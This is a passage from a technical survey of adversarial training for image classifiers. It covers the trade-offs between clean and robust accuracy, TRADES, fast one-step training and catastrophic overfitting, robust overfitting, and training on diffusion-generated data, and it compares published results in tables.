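Another explanation is that robust models need more data. In an example from *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019), ordinary training finds the right function from a few labelled points. The robust solution is shaped like a staircase, so learning it requires points along its whole length. The difference in clean error between robust and ordinary training shrinks as the training set grows, and extra unlabelled data mostly removes it.

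On real datasets, however, a larger training set can apparently open a gap in clean accuracy as well as close one. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when the training set was small, especially on MNIST, but that standard models overtook the robust ones as they added data.

Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, looked at which pictures robust models get wrong. Standard networks can memorise their training set, including its wrong labels. If a network learns a dog picture labelled "cat", it has to answer "cat" in a small area surrounded by dogs, and an attacker can push nearby dog pictures into that area. Adversarial training discourages such small exceptions. Sanyal and colleagues found that it didn't fit the mislabelled CIFAR-10 and MNIST examples they had identified, while ordinary training did.

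They also gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. A standard network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network got 997 training examples wrong, and 994 of those had random labels. But about 9,000 of MNIST's 60,000 training pictures would have had random labels, so the adversarially trained network still fitted most of them.

Ignoring wrong labels should not harm clean accuracy, but an unusual picture with a correct label looks much like a mislabelled one. If the test set contains a similar picture, a network that memorised the training picture will probably classify the test picture correctly, and a robust network may not. Sanyal and colleagues found such pairs in both datasets. The training pictures that only the robust network got wrong also tended to be ones that a network must train on to classify correctly, because nothing else in their class is similar enough.

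Their sweep of ε shows how quickly the cost can grow. They trained ResNet-50 networks, apparently on CIFAR-10, although the table doesn't name the dataset.

| ℓ2 budget in training | Clean accuracy, test pictures | Clean accuracy, training pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.25% | 99.98% |
| 0.25 | 92.77% | 97.23% |
| 1.0 | 81.62% | 86.03% |

Accuracy falls by about 14 points on both the training and test images, which suggests that these networks are failing to fit the training data, rather than fitting it and failing to generalise. The CIFAR-10 network of Yang and colleagues, by contrast, reached 99.84% accuracy on its training data. The two experiments used different norms and networks, so both explanations may be right in their own settings.

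### The TRADES loss and its weight

In ordinary adversarial training, ε is the main control over the trade-off, and TRADES adds a second. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, first divide the errors under attack into inputs the model already gets wrong and inputs it gets right but that lie so close to its decision boundary that the attacker can push them across. One of their CIFAR-10 models gets 43.39% of test images wrong under attack, made up of 15.08% that it gets wrong anyway and 28.31% that it gets wrong only because of the attack.

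TRADES has a separate term for each group:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\,L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\;\beta\,\max_{\delta\in S}L\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

Here f_θ(x) is the list of probabilities the model gives to the labels. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean picture. For the second term, an attack searches for the allowed change that moves the model's output furthest from its output on the clean picture. Training then pushes the two outputs closer together. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much this agreement counts relative to the ordinary loss.

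Implementations commonly measure the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical. Suppose there are two labels and the model gives the correct one a probability of 0.7 on the clean picture and 0.5 on the attacked one. The first term is −ln 0.7 = 0.36. The KL divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.08. With β = 1, the total is 0.44, and most of it comes from the first term, which measures the error on the clean picture. With β = 6, the second term is 0.49, which is larger than the first.

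The attack can't start from the clean picture, because the disagreement there is zero and so is its gradient. Zhang and colleagues add a tiny amount of random noise to the picture first.

The second term doesn't use the correct label, so it can also be computed on unlabelled pictures. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) takes advantage of this by having a standard model supply the missing labels. But a model can also satisfy the second term by giving the same wrong answer everywhere. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs lie on a line and their labels alternate in strips of width ε. The most accurate classifier makes no errors on clean inputs but fails on every attacked input, while a classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. Their loss leads to the first classifier as β approaches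 zero and to the second as β grows without limit.

They tested different values of β by training a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031 and attacking it with 20 steps of PGD. The last column below applies the earlier break-even formula to their results. It gives the share of inputs that attackers would have to alter before the β in that row led to fewer total mistakes than the β in the row above.

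| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Break-even share for this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 14% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 27% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 34% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% | 49% |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 61% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 75% |

The first increases in β reduce clean accuracy only a little, but the last ones add little robust accuracy for the clean accuracy they lose. Raising β from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.18 points and raises robust accuracy by 0.39 points, a gain about as large as the variation between training runs. This increase is worthwhile only if at least three quarters of all inputs are attacks, or about a quarter if a mistake under attack is ten times as bad as an ordinary one.

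These figures don't transfer reliably to other set-ups. Yang and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-10, but their clean accuracy barely fell between β = 1 and β = 6 (from 84.96% to 84.46%), while robust accuracy rose from 43.66% to 48.58%. On a subset of ImageNet, the same increase in β lowered clean accuracy by more than 3 points, and β = 3 already gave nearly all the robustness gain.

### Methods that improve both accuracies

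If a new method raises accuracy on both clean and attacked pictures, the older method lost more accuracy than it had to. *Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) trains two copies of the same network, one on clean pictures and the other on attacked ones. A third copy holds a running average of their weights. After 75 of the 120 passes through the training data, the method starts copying this average back to the other two at regular intervals so that they don't drift apart. The final model is just the averaged network, so it is no larger than usual.

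Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, question whether every training picture needs the same ε. They identified the pictures for which an attack with a tenth of the usual budget could change the model's prediction. Changing the training budget for these pictures hardly affected robustness but did affect clean accuracy. Reducing the budget for the other pictures badly damaged robustness. Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a smaller, fixed budget for the first group. It also makes two randomly altered versions of each picture, attacks both, and trains the model so that its output on a blend of the attacked versions matches the blend of its outputs on the unattacked versions.

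The table compares each method with the ordinary adversarial training result reported in the same paper. All robust accuracies are measured with AutoAttack. Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller, 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Method and dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 84.32% → 89.09% | 44.37% → 46.07% |
| Generalist, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 60.10% → 62.97% | 23.87% → 23.96% |
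| Generalist, ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 64.02% → 65.48% | 34.96% → 35.88% |
| RAAT, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 82.92% → 83.69% | 46.74% → 47.94% |
| RAAT, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 56.56% → 58.53% | 25.02% → 25.65% |
| RAAT, Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 46.32% → 46.77% | 17.07% → 17.88% |

Clean and robust accuracy both rise in every row, but mostly by a point or two, and the baselines are inconsistent. With the same type of network and the same ε on CIFAR-10, ordinary adversarial training reached 44.37% robust accuracy in one paper and 46.74% in the other. This difference is larger than either method's robustness gain, and the higher baseline is more robust than Generalist. The gain of nearly 5 points in clean accuracy is harder to dismiss.

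Another variant of RAAT, with a different loss, is more robust to PGD but has only 79.70% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Robust Alignment* calculates its headline improvements from whichever variant did better on each measurement, so they don't describe a single model. On a similar network, a version of RAAT built on the code of a strong recent method beat that method by 0.67 points in clean accuracy and 0.93 points in robust accuracy.

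A simpler approach is to average the losses on clean and attacked inputs, but this mostly trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy. In the *Generalist++* experiments, averaging raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3 points and lowered robust accuracy by more than 4.

*MixedNUTS* (2024) avoids retraining by combining the outputs of a standard model and a robust one. Suppose the robust model has a weight of 0.6 and the standard model 0.4, and an attack makes the standard model give a wrong label a probability of 1. If the robust model gives the correct label 0.9 and the wrong one 0.05, the mixture gives them 0.54 and 0.43 and is right. If the robust model gives them 0.6 and 0.3, the mixture gives 0.36 and 0.58 and is wrong. On clean pictures, the standard model can correct the robust model's mistakes if the robust model makes them with low confidence. *MixedNUTS* therefore adjusts the robust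 model's scores so that its confidence is higher when it is right than when it is wrong, with almost no effect on that model's accuracy.

The mixture reaches 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, 83.08% and 41.80% on CIFAR-100, and 81.48% and 58.50% on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 1.5 points higher than that of the model that led RobustBench in April 2026, and its robust accuracy is about 4 points lower. It therefore makes fewer mistakes than that model if attackers alter less than about 27% of the inputs. The mixture must run two networks on every input. Its standard models were also trained on large additional datasets, which accounts for some of their accuracy. Its main practical advantage is that the owner can later change the balance between clean and robust accuracy by changing the mixture's weights.

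### Choosing ε and β

The budget ε should come from the threat model, and 8/255 is only a convention for comparing CIFAR models. A sensible starting point is the largest change an attacker could plausibly make without altering the correct answer. The distance between classes sets an upper limit. If two pictures with different labels are less than 2ε apart, an attacker can turn both into the same picture, and the model must get one of them wrong. For the closest pairs that Yang and colleagues measured, this happens when ε exceeds about 27/255 on CIFAR-10 and 12/255 on SVHN. Training usually becomes difficult at much smaller budgets.

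It helps to train several models, including a standard one, and test them all at the attacker's likely budget. Testing each model at its own training budget would make the comparison meaningless, since a model trained at a large ε would face a stronger attack. The break-even formula can rule out some settings before anyone measures robustness. In the ℓ2 sweep by Sanyal and colleagues, raising ε from 0.25 to 1.0 lowered clean accuracy by 11.15 points. If 10% of inputs are attacks and all mistakes are equally bad, robust accuracy would have to rise by 100 points to make up for that loss. If mistakes under attack are ten times as bad, a gain of about 10 points is enough.

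A budget that is too large can also lower robust accuracy. A model must classify a picture correctly without an attack to count as robust on it, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. If the training task is too hard for the network to fit, both fall, as probably happened in the gesture network at ε = 2. Yang and colleagues saw a milder case on MNIST when they increased β from 3 to 6. In a small network, clean accuracy fell from 98.96% to 97.54% and robust accuracy from 96.66% to 93.68%. In a larger network, both rose slightly. They kept ε fixed, but a larger ε also makes the task harder to fit, so it is likely to have the same effect.

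Once ε is fixed, β = 1 and β = 6 are reasonable first values to try for TRADES. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues got 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy at β = 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% at β = 6. By the break-even formula, β = 6 is better if attackers alter more than a third of the inputs. Values in between are worth trying only if the expected share of altered inputs is near a third. The choice should be based on validation images kept separate from the final test set.

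Clean accuracy on the training pictures helps to diagnose a disappointing result. If it has dropped a long way, as in the sweep by Sanyal and colleagues, the network isn't fitting the data, and a smaller ε, a smaller β or a larger network may help. If it is still close to 100%, the problem is generalisation, and dropout or more data is more likely to help. Checking accuracy separately for each class and for any rare group that matters is also useful, because robust models seem most likely to lose accuracy on unusual pictures. A loss of two points overall could be a loss of twenty for a group that makes up a tenth of the data.

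## Choosing the attack used in training

Once ε and β are set, the main remaining drawback is computing time, most of which the training attack uses. With a ten-step attack, each weight update takes about eleven times as much computation as in standard training. A one-step attack only doubles the computation, but it can fail partway through training and leave the model with almost no robustness, even though the training loss still looks normal.

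### The cost of each attack step

Standard training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each weight update. Each attack step adds another pair, so an attack with K steps takes K pairs of passes, and the weight update takes one more:

$$\text{cost of adversarial training}\;\approx\;(K+1)\times\text{cost of standard training}$$

Training against an n-step gradient attack takes n + 1 times the compute of standard training, assuming the same network and the same number of weight updates. The factor is 2 for FGSM, which takes one step, 8 for seven-step PGD and 11 for ten-step PGD. In 2019, a group that trained an ImageNet model against 30-step PGD used 31 times the standard compute, spread over 128 GPUs. The formula covers gradient attacks on images, and attacks that search for harmful text can take far more compute.

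*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports training times that can be used to check the formula. Standard training of a large network on CIFAR-10 took 13 hours. For seven-step PGD, the formula predicts 104 hours, and the measured time was about 90. The formula probably overestimates a little because an attack step needs only the gradient for the picture, not the one for the weights. With ten steps, training would take 143 hours by the formula, or about 124 if the overestimate is similar. That is five or six days, and trying seven values of β could take about six weeks on the same machine.

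The attack steps run one after another, so they lengthen training but use hardly any more memory. The finished model classifies images as quickly as a standard one.

### "Free" training

A single backward pass can produce the gradient for the weights and the gradient for the picture together. PGD training uses only one of them each time. Shafahi and colleagues designed "free" training to use both:

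1. The computer adds the current perturbation to a batch of pictures and runs one forward and one backward pass.
2. It updates the weights with one gradient. With the other, it moves the perturbation by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss, then clips it to the budget.
3. It repeats this m times on the same batch, so that the perturbation can build up over several steps.
4. The next batch starts from the perturbation that the last batch ended with.

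The method makes 1/m as many passes through the dataset, so the number of weight updates is the same as in standard training. One drawback is that each perturbation is slightly out of date, because the method calculates it from the weights before their latest update. The network also trains on the same images m times in a row, which lowers clean accuracy if m is large.

On CIFAR-10 with m = 8, Shafahi and colleagues reached 85.96% clean accuracy and 46.33% robust accuracy in 785 minutes. Seven-step PGD training reached 87.25% and 45.53% in 5,418 minutes. The tests used 20-step PGD with ten restarts, and AutoAttack would probably give lower robust accuracy for both.

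Free training on ImageNet took under 50 hours per run on one workstation with four P100 GPUs. With a budget of 2/255 and m = 4, the network had 64.4% clean and 43.4% robust accuracy. Raising m to 8 lowered these to 58.1% and 40.0%. At 4/255, ordinary two-step PGD training took about three and a half times as long as free training but was 4 points more accurate on clean images and 4.5 points more accurate under attack. The paper calls this advantage slight, though it is larger than most of the gains reported for new training methods.

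### One step from a random start

Researchers had largely given up on one-step training by 2020, because models trained with FGSM usually failed against PGD. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) got it to work with a small change. Each attack started from a random point inside the allowed set, took one step of 1.25ε and clipped the result to the budget. This needs two pairs of passes per update, so an epoch (one trip through the training data) takes twice as much compute as in free training, but the method needed far fewer epochs.

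"Fast is better than free" used a one-step attack to train a CIFAR-10 network to 45% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 in about six minutes on one GeForce RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer graphics card. It estimated that the original PGD training would take 4,966 minutes on the same hardware. Most of the speed-up came from using a smaller network, half-precision arithmetic and a learning-rate schedule that needs fewer epochs. With the same changes, seven-step PGD reached 45% in 17.5 minutes. These changes therefore made training about 280 times faster, and replacing PGD with the one-step attack made it less than three times faster again.

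Comparing the methods at the 45% target also leaves out the extra robust accuracy that training with the stronger attack can provide. With longer training, seven-step PGD reached 50.69% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while the one-step method reached 46.06% in 12 minutes. Clean accuracy was similar, at 82.46% for PGD and 83.81% for the one-step method.

On ImageNet at 2/255, the one-step method took 12 hours on four of the same cards and matched the robust accuracy of free training, which took 52 hours. Its clean accuracy was lower, at 60.90% against 64.37%. For a few small MNIST networks, Wong and colleagues could calculate the exact robust accuracy at a budget of 0.1, which was 96.8% with one-step training and 96.7% with PGD. One-step training can therefore produce real robustness.

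### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues also coined the term "catastrophic overfitting" for the failure that had given one-step training its bad reputation. The model's robustness to PGD collapses, often within a single epoch, while its accuracy against the one-step attack rises. Robust overfitting is a separate, slower decline in robust test accuracy that occurs late in training and also affects PGD training.

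The one-step attack assumes that the loss rises in a straight line from the original picture to the edge of the allowed set. To see what happens when the loss stops rising this way, suppose an attacker can shift a picture by an amount t between 0 and 8.

| Shift t | Loss before the collapse, 0.5 + 0.1t | Loss after the collapse, 0.2 + 0.8t − 0.1t² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
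| 4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

At first, the one-step attack jumps to t = 8 and finds the highest loss, 1.3. Training lowers the loss at the points the attack finds, and the network can do this either by becoming robust or by bending the loss between those points. After the loss has bent, the gradient at t = 0 still points upwards, so the attack still jumps to t = 8, where the loss is now only 0.2 and training has nothing left to correct. PGD with steps of 2 stops at t = 4, where the loss is 1.8.

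Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured this bending of the loss in a CIFAR-10 network. They calculated the cosine of the angle between the input gradient at each image and the gradient at a random point nearby. The cosine is 1 if the loss is linear and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. Around epoch 23, the cosine dropped sharply, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Before that, the average loss under PGD had never been more than 5% higher than under FGSM, so FGSM's single step had been almost as effective an attack as PGD's many steps.

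The two groups disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggested that it makes the training perturbations more varied, since FGSM from the original picture moves every value by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing ten-step PGD to end with every value shifted by exactly ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD, so variety was not essential. They argued that a random start helps because it shortens the average perturbation, and a linear approximation is more accurate over a short distance. With a random start, a step of 1.25ε and ε = 8/255, the typical shift per value is about 7/255. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

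A random start only raises the ε at which training fails. Training worked up to ε = 6/255 without a random start and up to 9/255 with one, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was zero.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, studied the same collapse by training a ResNet-18 with plain FGSM and saving its weights every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, robust accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved gradually from a robust average of the weights to the collapsed weights. Along the way, the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level but robust accuracy fell by about three quarters, so minimizing the loss does little to move the network back toward the robust weights. This fits the bending explanation, since the loss doesn't include new peaks that the one-step attack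 misses.

### Checking for a collapse

The collapse doesn't show up in the training loss or in clean accuracy, which tends to improve. To detect it, Wong and colleagues recommend running five-step PGD on one batch of training images after every epoch. A sudden drop in accuracy against this attack means the model has collapsed. Training images are good enough for this check because the collapse affects them too.

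Five steps may not always be enough. Pan found that after the collapse, robust accuracy measured with a three-step attack rose to 86%, even though ten-step PGD broke the model. Each of the three steps was 2/255, so together they could cover at most 6/255 of an 8/255 budget. Ten steps are safer and still take little compute. Running them on a batch of 128 pictures adds about 1% to the compute for a one-step CIFAR-10 epoch, and running them on 1,000 pictures adds about 10%.

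The larger sample makes smaller drops visible. If the true robust accuracy is 45%, chance typically moves the measured figure by about 4 points with 128 pictures and 1.6 points with 1,000. A fall to zero is obvious with either sample. But Pan found that accuracy in healthy runs dipped by up to 6.5 points below its previous best, while the first bad epoch of a collapse showed a dip of at least 9.6 points. With only 128 pictures, it would be hard to tell a healthy dip from the start of a collapse.

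Saving the weights after each epoch lets developers go back to the last version before training collapsed, but that version is still not a good model. When Wong and colleagues stopped plain FGSM training just before it collapsed, robust accuracy was 38.86%, about 7 points below their best one-step result.

The final model should still be tested with AutoAttack, because a check after every epoch can miss some failures. One of Pan's runs collapsed while its ten-step PGD accuracy on validation images stayed high.

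### Remedies and their costs

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, directly discourages the bending by adding a penalty to the training loss when the gradient at a picture and the gradient at a random nearby point differ in direction. It prevented the collapse at budgets where a random start had failed, but it's slow because it requires computing how each weight affects the gradients. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compares more than 20 methods under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, GradAlign took 94 minutes, compared with 32 for one-step training with a random start and 116 for PGD. On Tiny-ImageNet, it took longer than PGD.

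N-FGSM, which Pau de Jorge Aranda and colleagues proposed in 2022, needs much less compute. *SORA* (2026) describes it as a random start with larger noise and no clipping. With noise of up to 2ε and a step of ε, a pixel value can change by up to 3ε, or 24 on the 0 to 255 scale if ε is 8. The attack still needs only two pairs of passes per update. In the benchmark, N-FGSM took 32 minutes and reached 47.77% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, about the same as GradAlign's 47.99%.

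N-FGSM is also evidence against the idea that shorter perturbations prevent the collapse. If the noise and the step are roughly independent, N-FGSM typically shifts each value by √(4/3 + 1) × ε, or about 1.5ε. Plain FGSM shifts each value by only ε, yet it collapses and N-FGSM usually doesn't. Perturbation length must therefore matter less than Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggested, at least when there is enough noise.

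Another remedy adds a penalty for pictures whose loss falls under an attack meant to raise it, as would happen in the invented example at t = 8 if the loss bent a little further. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few such pictures appear before the collapse, and that the penalty prevents it with almost no extra computation. In the benchmark, the penalty worked on CIFAR-10 when combined with N-FGSM. But on Tiny-ImageNet, the average robust accuracy was 8.74% with a standard deviation of 11.65 points, so at least one run must have failed badly.

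LIET, a 2025 method that Pan co-developed, reduces the information about the correct label that reaches the attack. It reached 49.99% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 43 minutes. On CIFAR-100 it was nearly as robust as the best PGD version, but its clean accuracy was 50.47%, compared with 57.62% for PGD. Other recent methods adjust the step size for each image. *SORA* describes one from 2025 that bases the step size on how closely the random noise lines up with the gradient.

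Pan's own remedy from 2026 replaces the network's weights with a running average of them when robustness drops. After each update, the average is 99.95% of the old average and 0.05% of the new weights, so it reflects roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs. A collapse takes only about 75 updates, which make up less than 4% of the average, so the average stays robust for a while. The method switches to the average if accuracy under ten-step PGD falls more than 8 points below its best, and training continues from there.

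This method also adds terms to the loss that keep the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close. It averaged 50.45% robust accuracy under AutoAttack over four CIFAR-10 runs, nearly the same as the best PGD version's 50.49%, in about half the time. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.15%, slightly above PGD's 26.90%.

Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset, and none did with it. But the reset was triggered in only one of the four, so there is little evidence that it rescues a failing run. Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. The method is also sensitive to the threshold. Raising it from 8 to 10 points in that one run delayed the reset by an epoch. By then the average was damaged too, and the final robust accuracy was 7.94%. Resets don't help plain FGSM training, because its average drifts along with the weights.

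### Reusing old adversarial examples

An attack can save time by starting from an earlier perturbation. Zhao and colleagues describe methods that reuse the perturbation from the previous batch, as free training does, or from the same image in the previous epoch. FGSM-PGI, a one-step method of this kind, reached 49.89% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 44 minutes. But storing perturbations uses memory, and FGSM-PGI needed 18.6 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, about four times as much as N-FGSM.

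Mahdi, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2025), in *MemLoss*, reuse old examples for a different purpose. They argue that as a network adapts to the latest adversarial examples, it can become vulnerable again to those from the epoch before. They therefore keep each picture's previous adversarial example, x″, and add a term to the TRADES loss:

$$\beta'\,\big(1-p_y(x'')\big)\;\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\theta(x'')\big)$$

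This works like the second term of TRADES, but on the old adversarial example. The factor in front gives difficult examples more weight. It is 0.1 if the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the old example, and 0.7 if that probability is only 0.3.

The table shows their results for ResNet-18 under AutoAttack. HAT is a variant of adversarial training designed to move the boundaries between classes no further than robustness requires.

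| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.85% | 48.84% | 54.26% | 21.98% |
| TRADES with MemLoss | 83.08% | 49.79% | 56.81% | 24.24% |
| HAT | 84.35% | 47.41% | 55.99% | 21.74% |
| HAT with MemLoss | 85.51% | 49.24% | 59.84% | 22.76% |

MemLoss improves both clean and robust accuracy in every comparison here except on SVHN, where it slightly lowered clean accuracy. It doesn't reduce the compute needed for training. Mahdi and colleagues still run a full ten-step attack on every batch, and the old examples need about one extra forward and backward pass per update. Storing those examples takes about 600 MB for CIFAR-10 at 32-bit precision. Reusing examples from more than one earlier epoch would need more compute and storage, and it gave worse results in their experiments.

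The absolute figures are probably a little too high, because Mahdi and colleagues chose the best version of each model by its robustness on the test set, which should have been kept for the final measurement. They did this for all the methods, so the comparison is less affected, but a gain of 1 point on CIFAR-10 could easily shrink if the experiment were repeated.

### Comparing the methods

Training times and accuracies from different papers are hard to compare because the networks, schedules and attacks differ. The figures below all come from Pan and Yao, who trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method at ε = 8/255 and averaged three runs. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack. A pass means one forward and one backward pass, and K is the number of attack steps.

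| Training method | Passes per update | Time | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Known failure or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | K + 1 | 116 min | 85.35% | 44.33% | Slow; robust overfitting |
| PGD with weight averaging | K + 1 | 117 min | 82.36% | 50.49% | Slow |
| Free | 1 | 33 min | 75.20% | 44.34% | Can collapse at larger ε |
| FGSM | 2 | 33 min | 69.17% | 37.28% | Collapses at this ε |
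| FGSM, random start | 2 | 32 min | 77.66% | 43.09% | Unstable here; collapses at larger ε |
| N-FGSM | 2 | 32 min | 78.59% | 47.77% | Less robust than the best PGD version |
| GradAlign | 2, plus the gradient penalty | 94 min | 79.39% | 47.99% | Slower than PGD on Tiny-ImageNet |
| FGSM-PGI | 2 | 44 min | 79.72% | 49.89% | High memory use on larger datasets |
| LIET | 2 | 43 min | 80.68% | 49.99% | Low clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 |

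Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or beat PGD with much less compute. This is true against PGD without weight averaging, but that comparison is unfair. They say that every method uses weight averaging, yet they list PGD with and without it, and the two rows differ by 6 points of robust accuracy. LIET should be compared with the averaged version, which is half a point more robust and takes 2.7 times as long. That is still a good result for LIET, although an independent test would be more convincing.

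The benchmark also makes unstable methods look safer than they are. It keeps the version of each model that did best on validation images, so a run that collapses in epoch 20 is scored on its weights from before the collapse. This is why plain FGSM still has 37.28% robust accuracy in the table. Variation between runs shows the instability more clearly, with a standard deviation in robust accuracy of 5.33 points for FGSM with a random start, compared with 0.41 for N-FGSM and 0.15 for LIET.

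Testing with PGD alone could have hidden another failure. ELLE, a method that encourages the loss to stay linear, averaged 47.19% accuracy under 50-step PGD but only 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25 points.

For a CIFAR-sized problem at the usual budget, N-FGSM is a sensible choice for trying out different settings, because it takes little compute and was stable in these tests. The final model can then use PGD with weight averaging if an extra hour or so of training is acceptable, or LIET if it isn't. At budgets well above 8/255, multi-step PGD is the safer choice. With early stopping at 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 30.65% robust accuracy for ten-step PGD and 22.24% for one step from a random start. Settings chosen with a one-step attack need rechecking before a long PGD run, since the best β or learning rate may be different.

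## Spending a larger budget on data, model size and training time

Once the attack is chosen, extra computation can go into more passes through the data, more training images or a larger network. Adding passes is the simplest option, but it can make the model less robust if the training set contains only the original images.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy on the test set under ten-step PGD. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, at epochs 100 and 150. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on attacked training pictures kept falling. They called this decline robust overfitting and found it on all four datasets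 they tried.

| Dataset and budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

In ordinary training, test accuracy usually holds steady or improves even after a network fits its whole training set, so developers are used to training for as long as their compute budget allows.

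Researchers still disagree about the cause. A common view is that the training set is too small. An adversarially trained network has to give the right label everywhere in the allowed set around each training picture, so memorising an odd picture probably distorts a larger region than it would in ordinary training. Smaller weight updates after the learning-rate cut may make this memorising easier. But robust accuracy still declined with smoother learning-rate schedules, and its peak was lower.

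The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that was most robust on held-out pictures. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training pictures and got 53.1% robust accuracy with a ResNet-18, against 53.3% for the version that did best on the test set. Early stopping also changed how they judged newer methods, because plain PGD training reached 57.7% at its best, slightly above the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained with TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%.

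Other standard remedies did worse than early stopping. When the ResNet-18 was trained to the end, the best weight decay setting gave 44.8% robust accuracy, and two kinds of data augmentation gave about 51%. Wider networks reached higher peak robust accuracy, but it still declined afterwards. Only extra data clearly beat early stopping. With 500,000 more images, labelled by a standard model, robust accuracy peaked at 59.8%, though it varied so much between epochs that the final average was only 52.9%.

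Weight averaging added 6 points to PGD in Pan and Yao's benchmark, but it doesn't reliably prevent robust overfitting. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used weight averaging, but without extra data, robust accuracy under AutoAttack still fell from 54.57% at epoch 86 to 44.89% at epoch 400. The average covered roughly the last 200 updates, or about eight epochs, which is far too short to preserve the weights from epoch 86. Clean accuracy fell by only about 2 points over the same period, so a developer who watched it alone could easily miss the loss of robustness.

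More recent methods are meant to make the last version of the network as good as the best one. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) blends the weights of successive epochs during training and reports a minimal gap between the last and best versions. Its method beat the best of four older methods by 0.4 to 2.2 points under AutoAttack on three datasets. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the attacker a different objective from the network's and reports no robust overfitting on CIFAR-10. Unless these methods also improve the best version, early stopping gets the same result with less training.

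### Training on generated pictures

Collecting more labelled pictures is often impractical, so Wang and colleagues generated them with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from pictures and can then turn pure noise into a new picture over several steps. Their procedure on CIFAR-10 was as follows:

1. They took a diffusion model trained only on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and asked it for pictures of each class. The requested class became the label.
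2. For a set of one million pictures, they generated five million and kept the fifth in each class that a standard classifier scored highest. For larger sets they kept everything.
3. They filled each training batch with 20 or 30% original pictures and the rest generated ones, and trained with TRADES at β = 5.

An epoch was still 50,000 pictures, so a larger generated set made the training pictures more varied without making training longer. The table shows results for a WideResNet-28-10 trained for 400 epochs, with robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack.

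| Generated pictures | Clean accuracy at the end | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.59% | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 100,000 | 87.47% | 58.85% | 53.42% |
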